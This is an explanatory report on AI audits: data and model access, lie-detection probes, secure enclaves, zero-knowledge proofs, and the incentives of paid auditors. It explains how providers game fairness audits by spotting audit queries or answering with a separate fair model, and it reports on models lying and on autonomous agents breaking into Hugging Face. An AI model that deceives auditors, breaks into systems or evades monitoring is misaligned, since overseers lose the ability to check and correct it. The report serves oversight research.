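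The practical version of the method also requires trust in a disguised program that records what happens on the developer's machines. Liu and Sharma assume that the developer cannot forge or modify it, but a capable developer with a lot to hide would have a strong reason to try. A slower version would replace this assumption with cryptographic proof. If the system works as intended, a verifier with access to the training data can confirm whether it contained a particular record. This would help auditors check for leaked test questions, at least exact copies.

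Zero-knowledge proofs are meant for developers that don't want to show anyone their data. Such a proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) explains how this works for training. The developer first fixes the data with a hash, then proves that the model resulted from that data and the declared procedure. The verifier sees neither the data nor the parameters.

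*ZKBoost* (2026) describes such a proof for XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees. XGBoost works well on tables of records, so the proof might suit the ranking company. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a proof for developers that train an existing language model further on their own data. It ties the proof to a record of where the data came from and which entries the developer was allowed to use. The proof covers only the additional training, not the data used to train the original model.

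Speed has been the main obstacle for large models. Liu and Sharma mention an earlier zero-knowledge system that needed just under a second per step for a model with ten million parameters. If the time grew in proportion to size, a model with two billion parameters would need about three minutes for each of many thousands of steps.

These methods connect a model to a data set, but they don't establish that the labels are correct or that the provider collected the records lawfully. An auditor can't check either if a proof hides the data. A provider could combine the two approaches by letting the auditor read a random sample of the data it has fixed with a hash, then proving that it trained the model on the whole set. The AI Act doesn't require any of this. For the ranking company, retraining is cheaper and easier to understand.

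### Trade secrets, privacy and copyright

Providers have good reasons to be careful with their data. The way they select and clean it may be what makes their product better than a competitor's. The records may concern people who never agreed to let an auditor read them, and giving an auditor copies of books or articles could raise copyright problems. A less respectable reason is that a full list of sources could help someone sue the provider. But refusing access doesn't fully protect the data. Goyal and colleagues note that outsiders can extract training data from a model just by querying it.

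Auditors can see the most when they work under supervision on the developer's premises, an arrangement Brundage and colleagues would combine with a strict nondisclosure agreement. They can read individual records, which they must do to judge labels or recognise a doctor's letter, and no copy leaves the building. But the developer may set the terms. After autonomous OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on the only external investigation. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers had to keep to seven questions agreed beforehand, they could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

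With remote queries, the auditor writes a program, and the provider runs it on the data and sends back the result. This works well for counting applications by occupation or finding records that are in both the training and the test data. The auditor needs some assurance that the provider ran the program on the real data, and a hash can help. The results can still compromise privacy, because a count of one can identify a person. The provider could withhold every count below ten, but then the auditor would not learn the exact sizes of the smallest groups, where coverage is likely to be worst.

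Summaries give auditors the least information. A table of applications by occupation would be enough to show the gap for nurses, but a summary can't report label errors that its writer never noticed. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that an AI system could summarise or analyse material too sensitive to share. It could read far more than a human auditor and might find things the provider had missed, but the auditor would still need a way to check that the system was reliable and that the provider had not tampered with it.

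Supervised access poses little risk to the ranking company. Its data set is small enough to search thoroughly, and an auditor who reads a few hundred applications learns little that would help a competitor. Auditors of a frontier model could read only a tiny fraction of its data, so they would have to rely mostly on queries and use supervised access to examine what the queries found.

The Act allows providers of high-risk systems to process data on ethnicity, religion and health to find and correct bias, if no other data will do. They may not let other parties access the data, and they must delete it once they have corrected the bias or its retention period ends, whichever comes first. These conditions, set out in Article 4a, don't apply to data on sex or age. The article makes no exception for auditors, even though authorities have a right of full access to test data. A cautious provider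 could run the auditor's test in the auditor's presence, before the data is deleted, and hand over only the totals for each group.

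## How much access to the model auditors need

An auditor who has read the training data still needs the model, or at least its answers, to find out what the model learned. The AI Act lets notified bodies look inside a model only as a last resort, and most other outside auditors get what the developer chooses to give them. Experiments published in November 2026 suggest that auditors' need for more access than this ranges from almost none to severe, depending on what they want to find out.

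### From outputs to weights

Suppose the ranking software is a neural network, as most advanced AI models are. It turns an application into a list of numbers and passes them through several layers of calculation. Each layer combines the numbers it receives according to weights, or parameters, that the developer set by training. The last layer produces a score, and the software shortlists the applicant if the score is high enough. An auditor can get access to more and more of this:

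- **Outputs.** The auditor sends in an application and learns only whether the software shortlists it. With a chatbot, the auditor sees the reply.
- **Output probabilities.** The auditor also sees the score behind the decision, which separates an applicant who narrowly missed from one who never had a chance. In a language model, these are the probabilities of each possible next word.
- **Internal activations.** The auditor sees the numbers that the hidden layers, those between input and output, calculate for a particular application.
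- **Weights.** The auditor can examine the whole network, calculate how a small change to an application would change the score, and train the model further (fine-tuning) to see what else it can do.

Grey-box access is anything between black-box access to outputs and white-box access to the weights, but experts define its limits differently. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) classifies fine-tuning as a white-box technique. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classifies it as grey-box unless the auditor can also define the goal of the training.

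Black-box access varies too. Charnock and colleagues count it as black-box access when auditors can query versions of a model without safety filters, or without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. An auditor who has only the public version may see a refusal and not know whether the model could have done the task. Readers learn little from a label such as "grey-box", so audit reports should list what the auditors were able to do.

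According to Vadlamani and colleagues, a company's staff typically have white-box access, trusted outside auditors grey-box access, and independent researchers black-box access. Regulators may have grey-box or white-box access.

### The argument over black-box audits

At the start of 2024, outside audits of the leading models relied mainly on black-box access, which Casper and colleagues argued was not enough. A model accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, so an auditor can easily miss a failure that only an unusual input triggers. An auditor with the weights can calculate which changes to an input make the model more likely to fail, and search in that direction. Researchers found several of the most effective attacks on closed models at the time by working them out on open models first.

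Black-box tests can also show that a failure exists but not that it doesn't. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot changes its answers to suit the user's politics. If it doesn't do so in a hundred conversations, it still might in the next one. It would be stronger evidence if the model's activations contained no trace of the user's politics, because the model would then have no basis for changing its answers. Casper and colleagues acknowledged that methods for reading activations were imperfect.

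Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but fine-tuning on a small number of new examples can undo that training. An auditor who fine-tunes the model can estimate what it would do for someone who stole it, which tests of the unmodified model can miss.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argued that black-box access is the minimum auditors need because it gives direct evidence about the system under audit, works with any kind of model, exposes less of the developer's property, and lets auditors repeat a test as often as they like. They also thought the results were certain to match the system's behaviour in practice, but that holds only if auditors and customers get the same system.

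Developers have several reasons to refuse auditors more access. Weights are valuable and easy to copy, and even output probabilities can reveal details of a model's design. Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators who work for several companies may carry know-how from one to another, and that supervising them takes staff time. In 2021, while lobbying the EU on the AI Act, Google said there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues called this unsubstantiated.

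Auditors also need enough time to use their access. Charnock and colleagues report that two evaluators, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. In a week, evaluators can run tests they already have, but they can seldom design new ones or repeat those that went wrong.

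### Why the number of queries matters

Suppose an auditor sends the ranking software 100 applications from men and 100 from women, and it shortlists 50% of the men and 40% of the women. The measured gap is 10 percentage points. A different set of applications would have given a somewhat different gap, and the standard error describes how large such chance differences typically are:

standard error = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

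Here p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applications. The example gives √(0.5 × 0.5/100 + 0.4 × 0.6/100) = 0.07, or 7 points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, from −4 to 24 points, so the auditor can't even be sure that the software puts women at a disadvantage.

With 1,000 applications from each group, the standard error falls to 2.2 points and the interval runs from about 6 to 14. The auditor can now be confident that the gap is well above the two points the earlier example's rule allows. Ten times as many queries make the estimate only about three times as precise, because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of queries.

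Real applicants for comparable jobs are scarce, but an auditor with black-box access can write test applications and easily add more unless the provider limits the number of queries. The results apply to real applicants only if the test applications resemble real ones.

Testing with pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex takes fewer queries. If the software shortlists the man but not the woman in 10% of pairs, and never the reverse, 100 pairs give a standard error of 3 percentage points. But pairs measure only the direct effect of sex, so they would miss a rule that penalises career breaks, which more women than men have.

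### What access, queries and computing power each add

Goyal and colleagues tested how far auditors can make up for a lack of access with more queries or more computing power. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to do the auditor's work on three tasks. They varied how many of the model's layers a probe could see, counting inwards from the output, how many queries it got, and how many parameters it had, as a proxy for the auditor's computing power.

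| | Fairness gap | Swapped answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How far apart are the average predictions for two groups? | Did the developer report the model's answer to a different input? | Is the model's reply a lie? |
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B, Qwen 72B |
| Access | Prediction, raw score, three hidden layers | Prediction, raw score, three hidden layers | Reply text, word probabilities, six hidden layers |
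| Number of queries | Between 4 and 100 for each estimate | Up to 1,400 for each model | Between 100 and 3,000 conversations for each model |
| Parameters in the probe | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |
| Measure | Average error of the estimated gap | AUROC | AUROC |

The number after each language model's name is its size in billions of parameters. AUROC, which researchers also used to measure Epic's sepsis model, is here the probability that the probe rates a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest reply, so guessing scores 0.5.

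For measuring fairness, queries and computing power mattered more than access. More queries reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points for all but the smaller probes, and larger probes reduced it by 2 to 10 points. Seeing more of the model reduced it by only 1 to 3 points. This makes sense because a fairness gap is a difference between averages of the model's outputs, which a black-box auditor can already see. The probes needed computing power to learn how to estimate a gap from a few answers, but an auditor who simply averages the outputs needs hardly any. For this task, Google's preference for testing inputs and outputs looks reasonable.

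**Swapped answers.** Goyal and colleagues simulated a dishonest developer who, when asked about one input, sometimes reported the model's answer to a similar input that had the opposite result. Probes given only the outputs did no better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.50, however many queries or parameters they had. Adding the raw score raised the average AUROC by 0.08. The hidden layer nearest the output added a further 0.06, the middle one almost nothing, and the one nearest the input 0.05. The layer nearest the input probably retains details that later layers discard, which makes a mismatch easier to detect there. With all these gains, the average AUROC was still only about 0.7, too low to accuse anyone based on a single answer.

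Probes for detecting lies reached an average AUROC of 0.90 with 3,000 conversations and no access to the hidden layers. With access to one hidden layer, they reached 0.92 with only 100 conversations and 0.98 with 3,000. Nearly all the benefit came from the hidden layer closest to the output, which added 0.13 on average, while each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. Larger probes helped little.

Full access added much more on Mistral than on Gemma, because probes given only the reply text scored 0.78 on Mistral and 0.91 on Gemma. Mistral was also the only model on which more conversations could make up for a lack of access to hidden layers.

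Even an AUROC of 0.98 leaves many false alarms if lies are rare. A detector with that score could catch 93% of lies and wrongly flag 7% of honest replies. Among 10,000 replies with 100 lies, it would flag 93 lies and 693 honest replies.

The probes did much worse on kinds of lie that were absent from their training data. These included denying knowledge of something because the user had stated a harmful intention, and contradicting the model's established description of itself. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one kind of lie, in which a model under similar pressure chose a different answer from its usual one, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than chance. Adding more training conversations often made results on new kinds of lie slightly worse, probably because the probes became too specialised.

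In the original task, a system prompt told the models to deceive, and the probes may partly have learned to recognise traces of that instruction. A model that lies without being told to would leave no such traces. Auditors should therefore not expect a lie detector to reach 0.98 accuracy in ordinary use.

The results on fairness and swapped answers come from tiny classifiers with five inputs each, trained on artificial data, so the exact figures may not apply to commercial systems. The charts also show the best of 64 runs for each combination of resources, so they overstate how well the probes typically perform. Goyal and colleagues did not vary access to documentation, training data or weights, although the teams that solved the auditing game had both weights and training data. The probes also could not choose their next query based on earlier answers, as a human auditor would.

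### Gaming a fairness audit

If a provider recognises an auditor's queries, it can change some of its answers to them and pass a fairness audit without making its product fairer. Providers can often recognise these queries because regulators usually have to announce an audit, or because the auditor uses an interface that the provider built for audits.

Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, calculated how few answers it would have to change. The minimum is

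(true gap − permitted gap) × number of queries from the smaller group

because each changed answer moves one group's selection rate by at most one divided by that group's size. If the ranking software has a true gap of 10 points, the rule allows 2, and the auditor sends 100 applications per group, the company has to change only eight answers out of 200. A bigger audit is no great obstacle, since a program can change 80 answers as easily as eight.

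Godinot and colleagues cite a similar case outside the laboratory. In 2025 Reuters reported that Meta had tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements in its public ad library. Meta then ran the same searches and deleted the scams it found. The library looked cleaner to the regulators, and Meta avoided the cost of checking all its advertisers.

An auditor who has only the provider's audit interface cannot detect this kind of manipulation from the answers. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023, since revised) proves this. The provider can answer the audit with a second, fair model, and its answers will look exactly like those of an honest provider whose only model is fair. More queries only measure the second model more precisely. *Under manipulations, are some AI models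 harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) found that a provider with a sufficiently flexible model can always game the audit without losing much accuracy.

The auditor needs information that the provider doesn't control. One option is a set of cases for which the auditor already knows the right answers, so it can spot implausible replies. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues showed in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) that this set must stay secret, because a provider that knows the set can always find answers that look both fair and honest.

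Auditors can also compare the audit interface's answers with those that customers received. An auditor of the ranking software could ask employers for last month's rankings and send the same applications through the interface. If the company has not updated the software in between, a different answer may be a sign of manipulation, but the two sources rarely match perfectly, so some differences are innocent. In a test on census data, Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues guessed people's sex from their names with 94.2% accuracy and allowed for the errors. They detected manipulation 70% of the time using 127 cross-checks out of 750 queries. The auditor must estimate the error rate from outside sources, because a provider that supplies it could hide manipulation among the expected errors.

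More cross-checks make an auditor much more likely to detect changed answers. If the ranking company changes eight of 200 answers without knowing which ones the auditor can check, the auditor has an 18% chance of catching it with five known answers and an 87% chance with 50.

Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues propose hiding the sample from the provider. The two sides agree on a large pool of cases, and the provider answers all of them. The auditor then uses a cryptographic method to retrieve the answers to a random sample without revealing which cases are in it. Because the provider can't adjust only the sample, it has to change answers throughout the pool, and any of those changes might be to a case that the auditor can check. In experiments with credit, criminal justice and hate speech data, this often roughly doubled the chance of detection. Retrieving an answer took from about a millisecond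 to under four seconds, depending on the size of the pool.

The gain depends partly on an assumption by Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues that the provider changes enough answers to be fairly sure of passing. A provider that accepts a higher risk of failing could change fewer answers, which would be harder to detect. Detection also remained unlikely when one group was very small, even with 50 known answers.

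### Access without handing over the model

Goyal and colleagues found that seeing inside the model helps auditors detect swapped answers, because a developer would have to fake many layers of activations consistently. It doesn't help if the developer shows the auditor an entirely different model. Auditors therefore need both a view of the internals and assurance that they are looking at the right model, while developers need assurance that nobody will copy the model.

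As with training data, auditors have the most freedom on the developer's premises. Casper and colleagues compare on-site audits to nuclear inspections, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. They also argue that auditors may leak less than employees, because AI companies regularly recruit each other's researchers. Charnock and colleagues also propose giving auditors temporary accounts that expire automatically and recording every file they open.

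A supervised interface works like remote queries to training data, except that the developer runs the auditor's program on the real model. To make this practical, the developer can supply a mock model for the auditor to develop the program on. Some requests are still risky because someone can reconstruct the model's weights by cleverly combining results. Casper and colleagues suggest letting developers object to particular requests and having a third party decide.

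Under both arrangements, the developer may learn what the auditor is testing. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that evaluators also have information to keep private. A developer that sees the test questions can train its next model on them.

Secure hardware can protect both sides. An enclave is a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner should be unable to read. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes how an evaluator and a developer can use one:

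1. The developer prepares the model and the code to run it. The evaluator prepares test questions and the code for the test.
2. One of them starts the enclave, usually on rented cloud hardware, and pays for it. This gives that side one privilege, the power to switch the enclave off.
3. The enclave produces a signed hash of its software, so both can check what is running on it.
4. Each side uploads its private material and code, and each reviews and approves the code before the test runs.

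In August 2026, Google DeepMind and its partners used this method on a commercial model for the first time (Isaac, Messing and Lum, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, 2026). The auditing institute AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unpublished safety questions from the benchmark consortium MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own questions. Google could not see the model's responses either, according to *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* by OpenMined, the non-profit that develops PySyft. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that only AVERI decrypted and graded the answers in its test.

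*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by OpenMined, describes an earlier trial that used an open model as a stand-in for Anthropic's. The 2026 pilot was the first in which both sides had confidential material to protect. It showed that the method works on one of Google's smaller models, but neither Google DeepMind nor OpenMined announced how the model scored or what the tests cost. The evaluators could see the model's answers but not its internals, so they had only black-box access. They also used Google's cloud, so they relied on Google's own hardware to keep their questions secret from the company.

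The hash identifies the software in the enclave, but a customer could still be using another model. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes publishing signed test results in a public registry, so that users can check whether they are using the model that passed. For this to work, the developer would have to run its public service on secure hardware too. The researchers built a prototype with Meta's Llama 3.1.

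That would slow the service down. The survey *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) identifies the encrypted transfer of data between the main processor and the graphics chip as the biggest bottleneck. Charnock and colleagues note that everyone involved has to be online at the same time. NIST, the US standards institute, is working with OpenMined on such evaluations and plans to use the results in voluntary standards.

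Zero-knowledge proofs do not require trust in a chip maker. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses them to certify properties that an auditor has defined, without revealing the weights. Producing a proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking a proof took less than half a second. These times cover only some of the model's operations. If every test question needed its own proof, 1,000 questions to the 13-billion-parameter model would take about 36 hours, and frontier models are much larger.

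### Which questions need which access

Brundage and colleagues would match the depth of access to the scope of the audit and the level of assurance it has to provide. The question under audit matters just as much:

| Question | Access to the model | What else the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| How large is the gap between groups? | Outputs | Often thousands of queries |
| Do customers get the same answers as the auditor? | Outputs; activations help | Real answers from customers, or proof of which model they use |
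| Does the model refuse a harmful request, or does a filter block it? | Outputs with the filter on and off | A description of how the parts fit together |
| What could a thief do with the model? | Fine-tuning | Weeks rather than days |
| Is the model lying? | Outputs and at least one hidden layer | Labelled examples of the relevant kinds of lie |
| Could a rare input trigger harmful behaviour? | Weights | Training data, and even then there is no guarantee |
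| Why does the software rank one group lower? | Scores and activations | Training data and documentation |

An auditor who wants to measure the ranking software's fairness should ask for several thousand queries and a sample of real rankings from employers before asking for the weights. If the company refuses to reveal its scores, the auditor can reasonably accept more queries instead. More queries would be a much weaker substitute in an audit of whether a frontier developer's model deceives users, since in the experiments 3,000 conversations did not, on average, make up for lacking access to one hidden layer.

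## Whether auditors paid by the audited can be relied on

An auditor with all the access it needs may still write a milder report than the evidence supports, because the company being audited usually chooses and pays it. Suppose two firms offer to audit the ranking software at the same price. One often criticises its clients, and the other has never given a bad report. The software's provider can hire the lenient firm, or hire the strict one and switch next year if it dislikes the result. Other providers will notice which firm is easier to please, so the strict one may lose work even if no client asks it to lie.

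Being paid by the audited company can matter even when auditors are honest. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a study of pollution audits, cites research suggesting that people find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's interests. It also cites a comparison of two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more where the agency paid by the companies probably had more business at stake.

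Auditors also have reasons to be strict, because they can lose their accreditation or reputation, or be held liable in court. The reliability of both repeated private audits and certification before release depends on whether these risks outweigh the hope of another contract, since the notified bodies that certify systems are also paid by the companies they assess.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

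The best evidence comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, heavily polluting plants there have had to hire an auditor who visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the state regulator. The system had several safeguards that people now propose for AI. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate.

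But the plants chose and paid their auditors, and hardly anyone checked the results. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000 to carry out. At that price, many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement at 473 plants in 2009 and 2010. About half the plants, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the others, four things changed:

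- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

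The researchers also had the colleges repeat some readings at plants under the old system. These plants' auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particulates, a harmful air pollutant, but 59% exceeded it in the repeat readings. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance. Many of the reported figures were just below the limit, where they would pass without attracting attention.

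The new arrangement cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants where they had the new incentives, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. Auditors still reported suspiciously many particulate readings just under the limit, which shows that some false reporting continued.

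Plants also polluted less. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28% according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network behind the study. The dirtiest plants accounted for most of the reduction, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator saving its harshest penalties for the worst offenders. The size of the effect is uncertain, because capping the few most extreme readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

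The researchers introduced the changes together, so they could not measure how much each one contributed. Reported pollution did jump when bonuses for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonuses helped. The researchers also argue that the changes depend on each other, since re-checks alone would do little if a lenient auditor could still win more clients, and random assignment alone would do little if the fee did not cover the measurements. In 2015, Gujarat began assigning auditors at random throughout the state, using software that leaves neither the auditors nor the regulator any choice.

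### What carries over to AI

The most useful lesson for AI is that the same auditors behaved differently when their income no longer depended on pleasing the client. This doesn't seem specific to pollution. Certificates and compulsory rotation had not prevented widespread false reporting, so accrediting AI auditors is unlikely to be enough.

Re-checks should also work for some AI audits. If an auditor reports that the ranking software shortlists men and women at nearly the same rate, a second team can send the same version a new set of applications and compare the results. Even a low rate of re-checks can catch an auditor that lies often. If an authority repeats 20% of audits, an auditor that files one false report has an 80% chance of escaping detection, but one that files five has only a 33% chance.

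But re-checking an audit works only if two teams can measure the same thing in the same way. Laboratories can do this for the particulates in a chimney, but nobody has an agreed method for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control. Two honest auditors could disagree about that, so there would be no clear basis for paying a bonus for accuracy. Re-checkers also need access to the version the auditor tested, which the provider may have replaced a week later.

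The markets also differ. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, so the regulator could do without a bad one. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on frontier AI safety evaluation, mostly in a handful of organisations that each specialise in an area such as deception or biological risks. Assigning auditors at random could send a specialist in biology to look for deception. An authority would also hesitate to disqualify one of so few auditors.

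Finally, the plants had reason to fear an honest report, because the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of them at least once in the year before the experiment. If nobody acts on AI audits, more truthful reports may not make the systems better.

### The PIP breast implants

While the auditors in Gujarat produced the false figures themselves, the French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) deceived its assessor for years by filling breast implants with a silicone gel it had not declared. The German notified body TÜV Rheinland had certified PIP's products, and inspected its premises 13 times between October 1997 and January 2010 without finding a breach, according to the medical newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin. About 30,000 women in France had the implants, and more than 18,000 have had them removed.

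TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) gives the company's side. Its auditors read the design file, batch records and manufacturing instructions, which all described the declared gel, while PIP systematically hid evidence of the undeclared one. TÜV Rheinland says its job under the rules of the time was to verify the manufacturer's procedures, not to test finished implants. It suspended the certificates when the fraud came to light in March 2010.

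The auditors missed that PIP had bought far too little of the approved gel for the number of implants it sold. An auditor could have found this without opening an implant, by comparing the purchase records with the sales figures.

The courts took years to decide whether TÜV Rheinland should have made that comparison. An appeal court in Aix-en-Provence cleared the company in 2015. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. But once there were signs that a device might not comply, they had to take all the steps needed to meet their obligations, as the Cour d'appel de Paris (2021) summarised the ruling.

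France's highest court then overturned the 2015 judgment. According to the law firm Jones Day (2019), the court reasoned that the subcontractor that carried out the inspections should have investigated further, because it said it had checked the raw-material records. DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) reports that in February 2021 the court in Aix found that TÜV Rheinland should have noticed "the obvious discrepancy" and ordered it to pay €3,000 to each plaintiff. There were more than 13,000 plaintiffs, so the total was at least €39 million.

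In May 2023 the highest court, the Cour de cassation (2023), confirmed that where there are signs of non-compliance, a notified body must check the devices or the purchase records, or visit unannounced. The court also partly or wholly overturned several appeal judgments and sent the cases to Lyon, although Le Quotidien du Médecin reported the ruling as final confirmation of TÜV Rheinland's responsibility. One problem, the court found, was that the appeal court had held the assessor liable for implants sold since April 2001, which contradicted its own findings that the fraud began in late 2002 and that the auditors should have noticed it in November 2004.

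These judgments concern negligence. Nobody proved that TÜV Rheinland was lenient with PIP to keep it as a client, and Citeline's *French Supreme Court Finalizes PIP Fraud Rulings And Executive Sentencings* reported that the criminal courts recognised TÜV Rheinland as a victim of the fraud. But an assessor that depends on its client's fees has little reason to look for problems when the law doesn't require it to.

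EU law now requires more of notified bodies. Mezher (2017), in *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies*, reported that the case had heavily influenced the revision of the medical device rules. The resulting 2017 regulation requires notified bodies to carry out an unannounced audit at least once every five years and test samples during it. For devices in the highest risk class, which includes breast implants, they must also check, where appropriate, that the quantities of material match the number of finished devices.

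These rules may not last. In July 2026, TÜV-Verband warned in *Medizinprodukte* that the Commission's planned reform would largely abolish unannounced audits. That December, it complained that the position of the European Parliament's health committee would also mean fewer independent checks. TÜV-Verband represents certifiers, who would lose work, but the PIP case is a good argument for keeping unannounced audits.

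An auditor of the ranking company could make a similar comparison by counting the updates in the release log and the bias tests on file. Twelve updates and three tests would mean that the company had released most versions without a bias test, however good its written procedure looks.

### New York City's bias audits

New York City has the longest experience with compulsory audits of hiring software. Since July 2023 it has enforced a law that bars employers from using certain automated tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. The auditor must not have helped develop the tool or have a financial stake in the employer or the vendor, but may charge them for the audit.

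The auditor calculates impact ratios, which compare each group's selection rate with that of the most successful group. If the ranking software shortlists 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. The employer must publish a summary, but the law sets no minimum ratio. Because no result counts as a fail, an auditor has less to gain from leniency than in Gujarat. A low ratio can still embarrass the employer or help a rejected applicant sue, so employers have a reason not to publish one.

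In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues reported that student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about the software.

The other employers may not have broken the law. Some may not use such software. The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human discretion, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does. An employer that always has a recruiter review the rankings may conclude that it needs no audit. Outsiders can't see which tools an employer uses or how, so they can't tell whether an employer that published no audit broke the law.

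The city also found few breaches. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement. The city's consumer and worker protection department had looked at 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. When the Comptroller's staff tested the city's helpline with calls about such tools, three quarters of the calls were misdirected.

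The New York evidence is therefore little help in judging whether paid auditors are honest. It does show that their honesty hardly matters if employers can decide they don't need an audit and nobody checks that decision.

### Audits of large platforms in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act leaves less room for such decisions, because the Commission designates the very large platforms and search engines that need an annual independent audit. An auditor must not have sold related services to the platform in the previous 12 months, audit it for more than ten years in a row, or take a fee that depends on the result. Each platform still chooses and pays its auditor.

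Platforms published the first audit reports in late 2024, many of them written by large accounting and consulting firms. Auditors generally found that platforms met most of the duties tested, but they also recorded breaches, so paying for an audit did not guarantee a clean report. They gave no conclusion on some duties, notably where the Commission had an open investigation.

An auditor has a decent reason to be cautious about a question that a regulator is about to decide, but that caution is also convenient for the client. Readers learn least about the duties in dispute, and can't tell from the report whether the auditor lacked evidence or preferred to avoid conflict. A regulator could ask auditors to publish what they found on those duties even if they give no verdict.

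Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, think paid audits need competition from outsiders. They define third-party audits more strictly than ISO/IEC does, requiring that the auditor have no contract with the developer. By that definition, accounting firms that audit their clients are second parties, and they may cater to those clients. Hartmann and colleagues also cite a concern about "audit capture", in which a platform uses its market power against its auditors.

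One proposal is to give researchers, journalists and civil society organisations a legal role. The Digital Services Act already gives vetted researchers access to some platform data, and the proposal would extend this to non-governmental organisations and investigative journalists. It would also amend the AI Act to allow third-party audits, with access to data and models, at least for high-risk systems. The proposal's examples of what outsiders can find include bias against immigrants in Rotterdam's system for detecting welfare fraud.

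The auditors in Hartmann and colleagues' proposal would have no client to please, and several could examine the same system. But they would still need money and technical skill, and they would probably look first at systems in the news. An obscure ranking program might go unexamined for years. The proposal is therefore more useful as a check on paid auditors than as a replacement for them.

### New rules for AI auditors in the United States

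In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, as Dougherty (2026) reported. From January 2028, each developer must hire an auditor with "demonstrated competence" to assess whether it has substantially complied with the law, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, adds that neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. This rules out owning shares but presumably still allows the developer to pay the auditor's fee, which would leave the main conflict of interest in place.

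Illinois will also find it hard to check the auditors. Developers need only publish a high-level summary of the audit report, and DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted version. A court might eventually see it, since developers must keep it for as long as they deploy a frontier model and for five years afterwards. Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, writes that the law "describes a profession that does not exist", so it is also unclear who will do the audits.

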